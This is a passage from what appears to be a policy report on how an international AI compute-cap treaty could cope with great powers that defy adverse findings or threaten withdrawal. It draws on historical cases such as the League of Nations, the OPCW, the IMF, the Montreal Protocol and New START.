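Russia's final break with the Council of Europe went differently from the dispute over dues. The Council suspended Russia the day after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russia announced on 15 March that it would leave, and the other members expelled it the next day. They also agreed to cover Russia's share of the budget, which they had not done in full before 2019. The European Court of Human Rights kept ruling on events up to 16 September 2022, but Russia passed a law to ignore every judgment after 15 March.

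### How China puts pressure on critics

China has mostly stayed in the organisations it dislikes, and it prefers to retaliate by withholding information from them. A WHO team spent four weeks in China in early 2021 looking for the origin of COVID-19, two of them in quarantine. That July the WHO proposed a second stage, including audits of laboratories in Wuhan. China's deputy health minister, Zeng Yixin, rejected the plan and said it showed "arrogance towards science".

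The WHO could not force China to cooperate. Its members must share information about outbreaks, but they have not given it the power to enter laboratories. In June 2025 its expert group reported that China had still not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients or details of the laboratories' work. The group thought the available evidence favoured a natural origin for Covid-19 but could not rule out a laboratory leak. China had therefore avoided an adverse conclusion without punishing anyone at the WHO.

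China used a related defence when it denied the South China Sea tribunal's jurisdiction. Even if an AI treaty made it a breach to refuse inspectors, a government could still argue that a particular building or model fell outside the treaty.

China uses economic pressure against governments rather than international bodies. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the pandemic's origins. Over the next year China imposed duties of 80.5% on Australian barley and up to 218% on wine, and restricted imports of coal, timber and lobsters. It said these measures dealt with dumping, pests and other ordinary trade problems. It lifted most of them in 2023 and 2024, after Australia elected a new government and challenged the barley and wine duties at the WTO.

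Despite the pressure, the WHO's members, including China, agreed by consensus in May 2020 to an evaluation of the international response. Australian miners and grain farmers found other buyers fairly quickly, though winemakers had a harder time. The pressure may have had a more lasting effect on other governments, which saw what could happen to the first country to speak out. A treaty could spare states that risk by letting the secretariat open a case on its own evidence, so that no government has to be the named accuser.

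China has also sanctioned officials. In March 2021 the European Union sanctioned four Chinese officials over Xinjiang, and China responded the same day by sanctioning ten Europeans and four institutions, including the committee of EU ambassadors that handles security policy. Those sanctioned by China could not enter the country or do business there. The European Parliament then refused to consider an investment agreement that China had wanted for years. Chinese sanctions hurt an official much less than American ones do, because a judge in The Hague doesn't need a Chinese bank or credit card.

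China's lobbying has been more successful. In July 2019, 22 governments signed a letter criticising its treatment of Uyghurs, and 37 replied with a letter praising its record. Chinese lobbying also helped to prevent a debate on the UN's Xinjiang report in 2022. In June 2019, China's candidate, Qu Dongyu, was elected head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization with 108 of 191 votes. A rival from Cameroon had withdrawn after China cancelled part of his country's debt, although nobody has proved a connection. If China could help choose the head of an AI inspectorate, it would have less need to attack the inspectorate later.

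### What an AI body could prepare in advance

Money is the easiest thing to prepare. If an AI inspectorate used the UN's scale, the United States would pay 22% of its budget. Suppose the United States withheld everything for two years, after which it would lose its vote. The reserve needed to cover the gap would be:

2 × 22% = 44% of one year's budget, or about five months of spending

If China withheld its 20% as well, the reserve would have to cover 84% of a year's budget, or about ten months of spending. The founders could collect that sum before the inspectorate started work, while both governments still wanted the treaty.

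They could also limit any state to 10% of the budget. The reserve against one state would then fall to 20% of a year's spending, but the other members would have to pay 80% of the total instead of 58%. A $10 annual fee on registered AI chips, paid by their owners rather than by governments, would raise about $200 million if it covered the roughly 20 million chips that Epoch AI counted. But American companies own most of those chips, and Washington could forbid them to pay.

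A reserve alone would not protect the inspectorate's access to banking. The inspectorate could keep its money in euros or Swiss francs at the host country's central bank, which the United States would be much more reluctant to sanction than a commercial bank. Staff would still need ordinary accounts and cards, and a special payment channel may not help them much. Britain, France and Germany created one in 2019 for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction and closed in 2023.

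The host state can also order companies to keep serving the inspectorate. The EU's "blocking statute" of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with foreign sanctions that the EU has listed. Quell reports that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, has called it the "nuclear option" for protecting the ICC. *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) urged the European Commission in November to activate the statute before the American licence expires.

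The EU's blocking statute has a poor record. The EU applied it to American sanctions on Iran in August 2018, but large European companies such as the oil group Total left Iran anyway, because the American market mattered far more to them than Iran's. The statute might work better for a court or an inspectorate, because a Dutch electricity supplier or a local bank has less business to lose in the United States than an oil company does. A host agreement could name the companies that must provide power, payroll and telephone lines, and promise to compensate them for American penalties.

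An AI inspectorate would have one weakness that the ICC does not, because it would need advanced chips to repeat parts of a training run. The companies that design such chips are mostly American, with a smaller group in China. If the inspectorate bought enough of both kinds in advance, stored spare parts and used software it could maintain itself, it could continue its checks for at least a few years after either country stopped new deliveries.

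An international inspectorate would also have to defend its computers. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a car beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. The OPCW was then working on the Skripal poisoning and the attack in Douma. An inspectorate that held American and Chinese training records would attract more capable intruders, so its most sensitive computers should have no connection to the internet.

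Staff are the hardest to protect. The inspectorate should not have its headquarters in either AI power, because the host government would control visas. It could promise legal help and several years' pay to anyone a state sanctions for doing their job. The treaty could also forbid sanctions on inspectors, but a government willing to break the cap might break that rule too. Congress could give stronger protection by exempting the inspectorate from the President's sanctions powers in the law that implements the treaty. It has made such exceptions before, including for books, films and other information. A later Congress could repeal the exemption, but only by a public vote, whereas the sanctions on Akane needed only a decision by the administration.

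## Do adverse findings make great powers leave?

Adverse findings have seldom made great powers leave an international organisation. States mostly leave because their policies have diverged from other members' policies. Great powers that resented a court have often rejected its authority but stayed in the treaty. It would be harder to keep them in an AI treaty, because leaving could bring a much larger reward, especially to a state that thought it was ahead in AI.

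### What predicts withdrawal

For *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas searched news archives for exits from 534 international organisations. They found 488 exits since 1914, of which about 80% were withdrawals and the rest were forced suspensions. The 387 withdrawals up to 2022 averaged three or four a year worldwide, and the rate has not risen recently.

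One account describes withdrawal as a last attempt to change an organisation after ordinary bargaining has failed. States are more likely to withdraw when they are dissatisfied or want different policies from the other members. Declining power also makes withdrawal more likely, because the state expects to bargain from a weaker position later. Nationalist and populist governments did not leave systematically more often, and nor did members of organisations with tough enforcement. The finding on enforcement is encouraging for anyone designing an AI board.

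Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that about 90% of threats to withdraw are never carried out and that about half the states that leave later return. The first figure should not reassure a board much, because some threats are dropped only after they have worked. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the charges for delivering foreign mail. It then negotiated better terms and cancelled its withdrawal before the waiting period ended. A government facing an adverse finding might likewise threaten to leave until the board dropped the case.

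Voting rules may affect whether states leave an international body more than its enforcement powers do. *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) analysed 188 withdrawals between 1945 and 2014. In any given year, states were more than twice as likely to leave a body that could bind them by majority vote as an otherwise similar body that could not. An independent secretariat roughly tripled the odds of exit, but powers of monitoring, enforcement and dispute settlement had no significant effect.

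Even doubling the risk of withdrawal leaves it low, because only about one in 2,600 observations in the full data set is a withdrawal. The result is also disputed. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) cites a later analysis that found no relationship between an organisation's authority and withdrawals from it. The evidence on disagreement among members is more consistent, since both approaches link it to more withdrawals.

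If the result on majority voting is right, a rule that lets an AI board find against the United States or China would also make them somewhat more likely to leave. A veto would make them less likely to leave. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, argues that veto rights have helped dissatisfied states remain members. *How negative institutional power moderates contestation* (Heinkelmann-Wild and Kruck, 2024) similarly relates a dissatisfied power's strategy to its opportunities to avoid outcomes it does not want. The two-member council in MIRI's draft treaty might therefore keep both countries in, but only because it could never rule against either country without that country's consent.

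Powerful states do not clearly behave differently from others. When Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild added a country's GDP or an index of its power to their model, neither had a statistically significant effect, although the estimate for the index is too imprecise to rule out a large one. Democracy had a clearer effect, raising the odds of leaving, perhaps because voters can punish a government for accepting decisions it opposed. The United States usually scored 10 on the study's scale of democracy and China −7. With everything else equal, that gap implies that the United States' odds of leaving are about 2.8 times China's.

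A leading state's exit can also lead other members to leave. In the same model, the odds of a member leaving were about 20 times as high in the year after the organisation's largest economy had left. Eight other countries left the UN Industrial Development Organization within five years of Britain's exit in 2012, although Britain was not its largest economy.

These models show which kinds of organisation lose members, but none measures whether a body had just ruled against the state that left, so the effect of a finding has to be studied in individual cases.

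### Backlash against courts

Legal scholars distinguish pushback, in which a government resists a particular ruling, from backlash, in which it attacks the court's authority. The political scientist Erik Voeten argued in 2020 that governments relying on populist support often start backlashes. After a ruling, they can campaign against the court as a foreign opponent, so a leader might gain votes by rejecting a finding even if the country gained nothing.

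In a 2016 paper, Karen Alter, James Gathii and Laurence Helfer compared three African governments' attacks on regional courts. Gambia tried and failed to restrict West Africa's court after it ruled in favour of journalists. Kenya obtained new limits on the East African court after losing a case in 2006. Zimbabwe did the most damage, persuading southern African leaders to suspend the region's tribunal after it ruled in 2008 that Zimbabwe had unlawfully seized white farmers' land. All three governments stayed in the regional organisations whose courts they had attacked.

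Great powers have made similar partial exits. In June 1973 the International Court of Justice told France to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on Australia and New Zealand. France kept testing, and in January 1974 it ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. In 2004 the court ruled that the United States had failed to tell dozens of Mexicans on death row that they could contact their consulate. The next year, the United States left the protocol that had allowed Mexico to sue but stayed in the underlying treaty, which also protects Americans arrested abroad.

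An AI power might prefer the same arrangement, rejecting the board's authority to judge it while still expecting its rival to obey the cap. A treaty could prevent this by specifying that a state that rejects either the board or the cap loses both. States would then have more to lose by defying the board, but a government determined to escape it would have to leave the treaty altogether.

States also tend to leave before a verdict. Burundi and the Philippines announced that they would leave the International Criminal Court after its prosecutor had opened a preliminary examination, long before any trial. North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, weeks before the IAEA Board's finding. A board that considered the risk of exit only when it was ready to vote might be too late.

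### The great-power record

The table sorts the main cases by what the state did. It includes Japan, Italy and Germany because they held permanent seats on the council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Left the organisation after a finding or penalty | Japan, League of Nations (notice in 1933); Italy, League of Nations (1937); Russia, Council of Europe (2022) |
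| Left a court's jurisdiction after an adverse decision, but kept the underlying treaty or membership | France (1974) and the United States (1985 and 2005), International Court of Justice |
| Stayed after a finding or low rating | United States and China, WTO; United States and China, FATF; China, Law of the Sea convention; Russia, ICAO |
| Left without a finding against it | Germany, League of Nations (1933); United States, INF Treaty (2019), UNESCO (2018) and WHO (2026) |

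Japan's withdrawal from the League of Nations is the best evidence that a finding alone can make a great power leave. In February 1933 the League's assembly voted 42 to 1, with Japan opposed, to adopt a report that rejected Japan's justification for seizing Manchuria, in north-eastern China. Japan's delegation walked out, and Japan gave notice of withdrawal a month later. The League had imposed no penalty, but Japan would have had to give up its conquest to satisfy the other members.

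Italy's exit is less clearly tied to the finding against it. The League found in October 1935 that Italy had gone to war illegally in Ethiopia, and its members imposed sanctions. They lifted the sanctions in July 1936, and Italy left almost a year and a half later, when it was moving closer to Germany.

Russia left the Council of Europe after losing its right to take part. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe a similar sequence in West Africa, where Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left their regional bloc after it suspended them over military coups. Suspension seems a particularly risky penalty, because a suspended state has already lost much of what it would lose by leaving.

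The third row would be much longer if it listed every WTO case separately. The United States has also stayed in bodies where it has unusual influence. Trump's list of 66 organisations to leave did not include the UN, where the United States has a veto, or the World Bank, where it has the largest voting share.

This record probably understates the danger, because a body may avoid findings that it expects to provoke an exit. Suppose a board could find great powers noncompliant in 20 cases, and the accused would leave in ten of them and stay in the other ten. If the board issued findings in all ten safe cases but only two of the risky ones, observers would see two exits after 12 findings, or 17%. If it issued all 20 findings, the rate would be 50%.

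UN members showed such caution, for example, when they did not apply the rule on unpaid dues to the Soviet Union. The League's members left oil out of their sanctions on Italy after Mussolini warned that an oil embargo would mean war. Great powers also stay out of bodies likely to rule against them, such as the International Criminal Court. We therefore cannot tell from the available cases how often a great power would leave if a board always followed the evidence.

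### When is leaving worth it?

A simple rule helps to separate the motives. A state leaves when:

gain from freedom + penalties avoided > loss of others' restraint + cost of exit

The gain from freedom is what the state could achieve without the treaty's limits. Penalties avoided include only those that would end if the state left. The loss of others' restraint is the harm it would suffer once other states were also free of the limits. The cost of exit covers damage to its reputation and any new punishment for leaving.

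Leaving a treaty or international organisation damages a state's reputation, but probably only modestly for the United States or China. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite research showing that states leaving economic organisations are less likely to make a bilateral trade agreement the following year. Other countries also ratify fewer new treaties with states that have left earlier ones. But most governments could not easily refuse to deal with either of the two largest economies.

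The next table applies the rule to a mild finding, such as an order to retire one model, and a severe one, such as a long ban on large training runs. The numbers are invented and have no units.

| | Mild finding | Severe finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from freedom | 40 | 40 |
| Penalties avoided | 10 | 60 |
| Loss of others' restraint | 60 | 60 |
| Cost of exit | 20 | 20 |
| Comparison | 50 is less than 80 | 100 is more than 80 |
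| Decision | Stay | Leave |

Leaving the treaty would give the state a net loss of 40 (60 + 20 − 40), so it would leave if the penalty exceeded 40. A penalty that ends on exit therefore can't make it lose more than 40. Raising the penalty from 40 to 60 would make the state leave without deterring it any more from cheating.

In practice a board would not know where that limit lay. Suppose it knew only that the state's net loss from leaving was between 20 and 60, with every value equally likely. The state knows its own figure and either accepts the penalty or leaves, whichever means a smaller loss.

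| Penalty | Chance that the state leaves | Average loss to a state found in noncompliance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 10 |
| 30 | 25% | 28.75 |
| 50 | 75% | 38.75 |
| 60 | 100% | 40 |

Heavier penalties deter more, but with diminishing returns. Raising the penalty from 10 to 30 adds almost 19 points to the violator's expected loss and creates a one-in-four chance that it leaves. Raising it further to 50 adds only 10 more points and makes leaving three times as likely. On these numbers, a penalty of about 30 looks sensible unless the board thinks it could manage without the accused state.

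Penalties that continue after exit avoid much of this trade-off. Suppose half of the severe penalty in the first example were a chip embargo that other countries would keep in place even if the state left. Leaving would then avoid 30 points instead of 60. The total in favour of leaving would fall to 70, less than the 80 against, so the state would stay. Losing a vote or a seat, by contrast, no longer matters to a state once it has left.

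### Would an AI power leave?

The best reason to expect the United States and China to stay in a treaty that capped training compute is that if either left, the other would almost certainly stop observing the cap. A government that joined mainly to restrain its rival would immediately lose the treaty's main benefit. By contrast, most members that leave UNESCO can expect it to carry on without them, and they lose little if the other members stop cooperating.

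A lead could change that calculation. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If a US government believed that six months was enough to gain a lasting military or economic advantage, its gain from freedom in the example above might rise from 40 to 75. It would then have 85 points in favour of leaving and 80 against, so even the mild finding would make it leave.

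If the state that was behind would gain only 20 from its own freedom and lose 80 from its rival's, it would have 80 points in favour of leaving after a severe finding and 100 against. It would accept the heavier penalty and stay because it would expect to lose the race. The same finding could therefore make the leader leave but not the follower, and a board that punished the leader more gently to keep it in the treaty would soon lose the follower's trust.

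A finding would also tend to come when leaving had become more attractive to the accused government. In the data-centre case, that government would have just trained a model beyond the cap, which might have given it a lead. If the model could speed up AI research, the government would gain more by leaving than it would have before the violation. Both governments might also believe they were ahead, since each would know more about its own secret work than about its rival's.

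Fear of the technology, though, gives a great power a reason to stay. Scher and colleagues think a race to superintelligence could kill everyone, including the winner's own citizens. A government that agreed would see little gain in leaving the treaty to race, even if it were ahead. The risk of exit therefore depends partly on whether a country's leaders still share the fear that led it to sign, and a new president or party leader might not.

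If one of the two did leave, the treaty might not survive. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied 532 organisations and found that withdrawals on average did not make an organisation more likely to collapse, but withdrawals by founding members did. Exits by economically powerful members seemed to help organisations survive, often because the exit led to reforms or the state later returned.

That is little comfort for an AI treaty, since the United States and China would be founders as well as the largest economies, and without them inspectors would lose most of what they were there to check. A better comparison is the international commission for the Elbe and Oder, which collapsed after Germany left in 1936. Both rivers ran through Germany, so the other members had little left to manage. A later return would not help much. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2003, almost two decades after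 its first withdrawal. In that much time, a rival freed from an AI cap could train many generations of models.

### Could a treaty make leaving harder?

Most arms control treaties let states leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, the Chemical Weapons Convention 90 days and the Outer Space Treaty a year. Exit clauses are especially common in organisations where some states have more votes than others. The Loop reports that 77% of these organisations have one and that the clauses do not make withdrawal more likely. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found slightly more withdrawals where a clause existed, but the link was statistically weak. The causation might also be reversed, because founders who expect departures have more reason to write rules for them.

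MIRI's draft has a much stricter withdrawal clause. Under Article XV, a state may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests", wording close to that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It must give 12 months' notice, and during that time it must either move all its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to places abroad that the Executive Council has approved or make them permanently unusable. A cluster counts as large if it is equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. After leaving, the state would still face Protective Actions if it appeared to be developing superintelligence.

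Scher and colleagues say that this goes further than the earlier withdrawal clauses they could readily find. In the decision rule, it is meant to reduce the gain from freedom almost to zero, because a state without chips could not train a large model. It might work against a small country that imported its chips and had no powerful ally.

It would be very unlikely to hold against the United States, which would have to export or destroy most of the world's AI computing power. China would have to give up the factories it is building to end its dependence on American technology. Both would also keep their Executive Council vetoes during the notice period, so the departing state could apparently block any plan for its own chips.

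The League of Nations set a milder condition for leaving. Its covenant let a member withdraw after two years' notice if it had fulfilled all its international obligations. When Japan's notice expired in March 1935, it still occupied Manchuria, and it kept the Pacific islands it governed under a League mandate. The other members could have refused to recognise the withdrawal, but that would not have removed Japanese troops from Manchuria.

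Modern great powers have respected notice periods more often, usually when they lost little by waiting. The United States did not test a missile banned by the INF Treaty until 16 days after its withdrawal took effect, but it had already suspended its obligations, which let it prepare while it waited. In 2003 North Korea claimed that it needed to give only one day's notice to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended.

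A 12-month notice period would be more useful if it freed the other parties from the cap immediately. If a country that was six months ahead obeyed the cap until it left, while its rival resumed training on the day of the notice, the rival would be about six months ahead by the end of the year. A government would hesitate to give notice on those terms. It could ignore the notice period and start training at once, but inspectors could detect that open breach much more easily than a secret one. But a notice given as a bluff could restart the race.

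Scher and colleagues mention three stronger devices that they left out of their draft. The first is a pair of "killswitches" that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chip clusters. These would remove much of the temptation to leave, but they would also be an obvious target for hackers and would let either side cripple the other's economy in a crisis or by mistake.

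The second device is a lock inside every new chip, so that the chip needs regular approval from several parties to keep running. If a state left the treaty, the others could stop approving its chips. This would be less dangerous than a killswitch if the rules required several refusals to shut chips down, because no single government could do it alone. But chips made before the treaty would have no lock, and a state with its own factories could secretly make more without one.

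The third is to put the most important data centres in other countries, whose governments could seize them if the owner left the treaty. This would provide physical collateral, which was missing when Japan and North Korea gave notice. But the host would have to be willing to defy a great power, and the United States could probably pressure most potential hosts into returning its chips. It might work better for two powers to each keep a large share of their chips on the other's territory, so that either would lose them by leaving, although both armed forces would hate the idea.

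## Can a violation be handled without a formal finding?

Governments can deal with a violation without a formal finding, and they usually do when the violator is a great power. Quiet methods have worked best when the state admitted the problem and had little to gain from prolonging it. They have worked slowly, or not at all, when the state wanted to keep what it had built, which is more likely in the data-centre case.

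### Do violators need help or punishment?

Scholars disagree about why states break treaties. In *On Compliance*, the American lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states seldom do so deliberately, and that more often the treaty is ambiguous, the state lacks the money or skill to carry it out, or the changes it promised take longer than expected. They regard sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, and think a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of overall compliance. People who share this approach, known as the management school, prefer consultation, technical help and transparency over punishment.

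All three causes could occur under an AI treaty. The dispute over one training run or two comes from ambiguity. A government lacks capacity if its regulator has too few engineers to check a company's logs, and it needs time if it is still installing meters in its data centres.

The best-known reply comes from the enforcement school. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly keep their treaties but suspect this is because they mostly sign easy ones. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. She concludes that rehearsals are useless because both orchestras make few mistakes, but the orchestra that rehearses less may have chosen easier music.

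They call a treaty "deep" if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. SALT II, a US-Soviet agreement of 1979, was shallow because it let each side's nuclear weapons increase by 50–70%. In their model of a deep agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and promise to cut them, and each responds to cheating by suspending the deal for a time. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Even the threat of ending cooperation forever can't sustain a cut of more than 37.19%, because deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the treaty's benefits. The figures depend on assumed payoffs, but the reasoning applies to AI.

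A fixed compute cap would probably become harder to keep every year. If the largest training runs would reach 10^27 FLOP this year without a treaty and then quadruple annually, a cap at 10^27 would require no cut at first, a 75% cut after one year and a cut of about 94% after two. Patient consultation might be enough to resolve a violation in the first year but have almost no chance of working by the third.

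Downs and colleagues' historical evidence is more mixed than their model. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an ambitious agreement that its members deliberately broke. The Japanese cruiser *Atago*, 20% over its announced size, fits that description. But they also count two American aircraft carriers that weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. The US Navy defended those by citing a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack. That dispute was over wording, much like the one over counting training runs. Their example of the battleship *Yamato* is wrong, since Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had expired.

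Each school probably describes a different kind of case. Consultation can settle how to count training runs, but it is much less likely to make a government give up a model it wants to keep.

### Leaving out the word "noncompliance"

The United States and Russia both missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's deadline of 29 April 2012 for destroying all their chemical weapons, and the other members chose not to call it a violation. The convention allowed no further extension. Russia had declared about 40,000 tons and the United States about 28,000. By the end of 2011, Russia had destroyed 60% of its most dangerous category and the United States 90%, according to the OPCW. The organisation's head, Ahmet Üzümcü, asked governments to view the coming default "dispassionately and objectively", the Arms Control Association reported.

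On 1 December 2011, members voted 101 to 1 for a text that did not say whether missing the deadline would be a breach. The text, OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), attributed the delay to reasons "unrelated to the commitment" of the United States, Russia and Libya. It required each state to submit a detailed plan with a completion date and to report its progress at every regular session of the Executive Council. The Director-General had to report separately, using information from inspectors. Council delegations would visit the United States and Russia in alternate years and, if possible, meet members of their parliaments.

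Iran cast the only vote against. According to the Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC's 2012 Deadline*, its ambassador had called the American delay "a clear-cut case of non-compliance" but did not mention Russia. Iran wanted the members to recognise noncompliance and report it to the UN. It had a quarrel with Washington over its nuclear programme, but its legal argument was sound. In *Train Wreck*, the Georgetown law professor Koplow (2012) also concluded that the United States and Russia were in "material breach", and urged the United States to admit it publicly instead of trying to "finesse" the problem.

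*The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), an article in an American law journal, classifies the decision as an informal noncompliance procedure. It also notes that the US State Department told the Senate in 1993 that the Council's power to "address any concern" did not include deciding whether a state had violated the convention. The US government wanted each government to decide that for itself. If an AI treaty used similarly vague wording, the United States could argue that the board had no authority to make a finding.

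Both countries eventually destroyed all the weapons they had declared. Russia finished in September 2017, 21 months after the date in its plan. The United States destroyed its last declared munition on 7 July 2023, as the OPCW (2023) confirmed, slightly ahead of its September target. But neither country had much use for ageing stocks that were expensive to guard, so both would probably have finished without the reports and visits. The procedure also covered only what they had declared. In March 2018, about five months after Russia finished, the attackers of Sergei Skripal used a nerve agent that Russia had never declared.

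OPCW members treated Syria much more harshly in 2021, suspending its voting rights in a move Al-Monitor (2021) called unprecedented. Syria had used chemical weapons, so power alone does not explain the difference. Albania, a small country, also escaped punishment when it missed its 2007 deadline by a few months after an incinerator burned out. Still, other governments would reasonably ask whether an AI board would be as patient with them as with Washington.

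Under heavier pressure, the IMF gave up on applying a label to a great power's currency. In June 2007 it adopted new rules on exchange rates, which it said would clarify which policies countries should avoid (IMF 2007). Its staff were supposed to say when a currency was in "fundamental misalignment", meaning far from a sustainable value. That label was milder than a finding that a country had broken its obligation not to manipulate its currency. China was the most prominent target, according to the Brookings Institution's *A flop and a debacle*. Its representative on the IMF board was the most vocal opponent of the text, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Heated exchanges over exchange rates* (2007).

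The United States was the first country affected by the new rules. Bretton Woods Project's *IMF surveillance role fundamentally misaligned* (2007) recounts that in August 2007 the IMF's annual report on the American economy called the dollar overvalued, and that the next day a Treasury official told Congress that no reliable method could determine a currency's proper value. He was opposing a bill to punish China for its cheap currency, so he had reasons beyond defending the dollar.

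China blocked its own annual review from 2007 until the IMF reversed its guidelines in June 2009, according to City A.M.'s *IMF to begin discussions on its delayed review of China’s economy*. Without naming China, the IMF acknowledged in *The 2007 Surveillance Decision* (2009) that a "fear of labeling" may have made some assessments less candid, and that disputes over labels were the main reason reviews of a few members had fallen far behind. The staff no longer had to use the term, and the IMF reserved formal findings for "the most egregious cases".

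Dropping the label got the review moving again, which matters when an organisation depends on access. But it also showed members that they could change the rules by refusing to cooperate. Even after the IMF replaced its whole approach in 2012, the IMF evaluator Stedman (2017), in *IMF Exchange Rate Policy Advice*, found doubts about whether it treated countries evenly. An AI secretariat that planned to publish a rating such as "not confirmed" should expect a similar boycott, and would need a treaty rule that penalised boycotts.

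### Help before blame

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets a state start a procedure against itself. A state that expects to miss a target can explain why to a ten-member committee, which looks for a solution and recommends it to all the treaty's members.

Russia was due to stop using CFCs, chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, by January 1996. It asked for a grace period, and the committee treated the request as a self-report. Russia also supplied CFCs to much of the former Soviet Union, which made its case "a most serious challenge" for the treaty, according to *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman 1996).

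In December 1995, a few weeks before Russia would have been in breach, the members supported international aid for it but also limited its exports. Those exports were hard to check. According to a committee record published by UNEP, the UN's environment agency, Russia had reported its production but not its consumption, recycling or exports in any detail, although selling to a country outside the treaty would itself be a violation. The members formally recorded Russia's noncompliance only after they had agreed on a way to fix it.

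Russia closed its CFC factories at the end of 2000, five years late, with foreign money. The aid was only part of the reason, since RFE/RL's *Russia* (1997) reported that the country's economic crisis had already cut its CFC use by half. The procedure was friendly, but its export limits also put some pressure on Russia. Neither the United States nor China would need a grant to obey a compute cap, so an AI treaty would have to offer governments something else for reporting their own violations early. For example, it could let a government that reported exceeding the cap within a week keep the model under seal instead of deleting it.

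China's case under the same treaty started with outside measurements. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. The next year, a second team used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese officials questioned the scale of the emissions but inspected foam factories and tightened enforcement. Emissions from the region had fallen back to their earlier level by 2019. The treaty's members asked for better monitoring and more information but made no finding against China.

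This is the most encouraging case for quiet handling, because a great power stopped a violation within about two years of its exposure. But it was an easy case for Beijing, because the producers were private firms breaking Chinese law and the government gave up little by closing them. A government might act as quickly against a company that had hidden a training run from its own regulators, but probably not against a project it had approved. CFC-11 also drifts across borders, so foreigners can measure it without permission, but a training run releases nothing into the air that they could measure.

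### Private talks between two rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to handle such disputes. It dealt with questions about the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the SALT I agreement on the missiles themselves. The commission had no inspectors and took no votes. Delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

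Privacy helped when both governments wanted a solution. In early 1976 Soviet officials admitted to the commission that they were late in dismantling 41 old missile launchers. They agreed not to start sea trials of any more replacement submarines until the dismantling was done, and they finished it within months. A Soviet complaint about shelters that the United States had put over its missile silos took longer to resolve. SALT I banned deliberate concealment, and Chayes and Chayes describe the shelters as an American attempt to exploit the rule's limits. The two sides settled the issue in the text of SALT II.

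The commission failed to settle a dispute over a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one stood about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. American satellites spotted it in 1983. The Soviet delegation told the commission it was for tracking spacecraft. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of a violation in January 1984 and later refused to conclude a new arms treaty while the radar stood. In 1989, under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union agreed to demolish it and admitted the violation.

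Chayes and Chayes regard the Krasnoyarsk radar as the only alleged Soviet arms control violation that could not reasonably be disputed. They also report speculation that the United States had encouraged it by not reacting when Moscow earlier built similar radars up to 400 kilometres from the border. Quietly tolerating small breaches may therefore encourage larger ones, which is a problem for a compute cap that a government can exceed a little at a time.

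The United States could spend six years on the radar dispute because the radar never came into operation. A US-China commission on AI would have far less time, so it would need to meet within days and have a deadline after which either side could take an unresolved case to other states.

### When one government gives the verdict

A government can also announce a violation by itself. The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them restart, complaining that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching American sites. It then postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission.

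On 31 January 2023 the US State Department told Congress that Russia was violating the New START treaty because it had blocked inspections and failed to meet with the United States. Three weeks later Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, though he promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits. The United States responded to the suspension by withholding data, notifications and inspectors' visas. Inspections never resumed, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in place.

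The American finding did not restore access. It probably did not destroy the treaty either, since relations had already collapsed over Ukraine, and Putin blamed the treaty's breakdown on Western support for Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber airfields. In practice, the finding mainly gave Washington a legal basis for its countermeasures. No neutral body examined Russia's complaint about travel, so other governments had to decide for themselves which side to believe.

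National verdicts can also change with politics. In August 2019, during a trade war, the US Treasury named China a currency manipulator. Days later, an IMF review found China's currency broadly in line with economic conditions. The Treasury withdrew the label in January 2020, two days before the countries signed a trade deal. An American or Chinese verdict on a training run could just as easily become a bargaining chip, and governments that had punished the accused because of it would look foolish if it were withdrawn.

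### Saying "unable to verify"

The State Department's 2023 report treated the warhead limit differently from inspections. It said the United States could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit throughout 2022, but that this was not a finding of noncompliance. That wording shifts the burden to the inspected state, which must provide the missing information if it wants a clean report.

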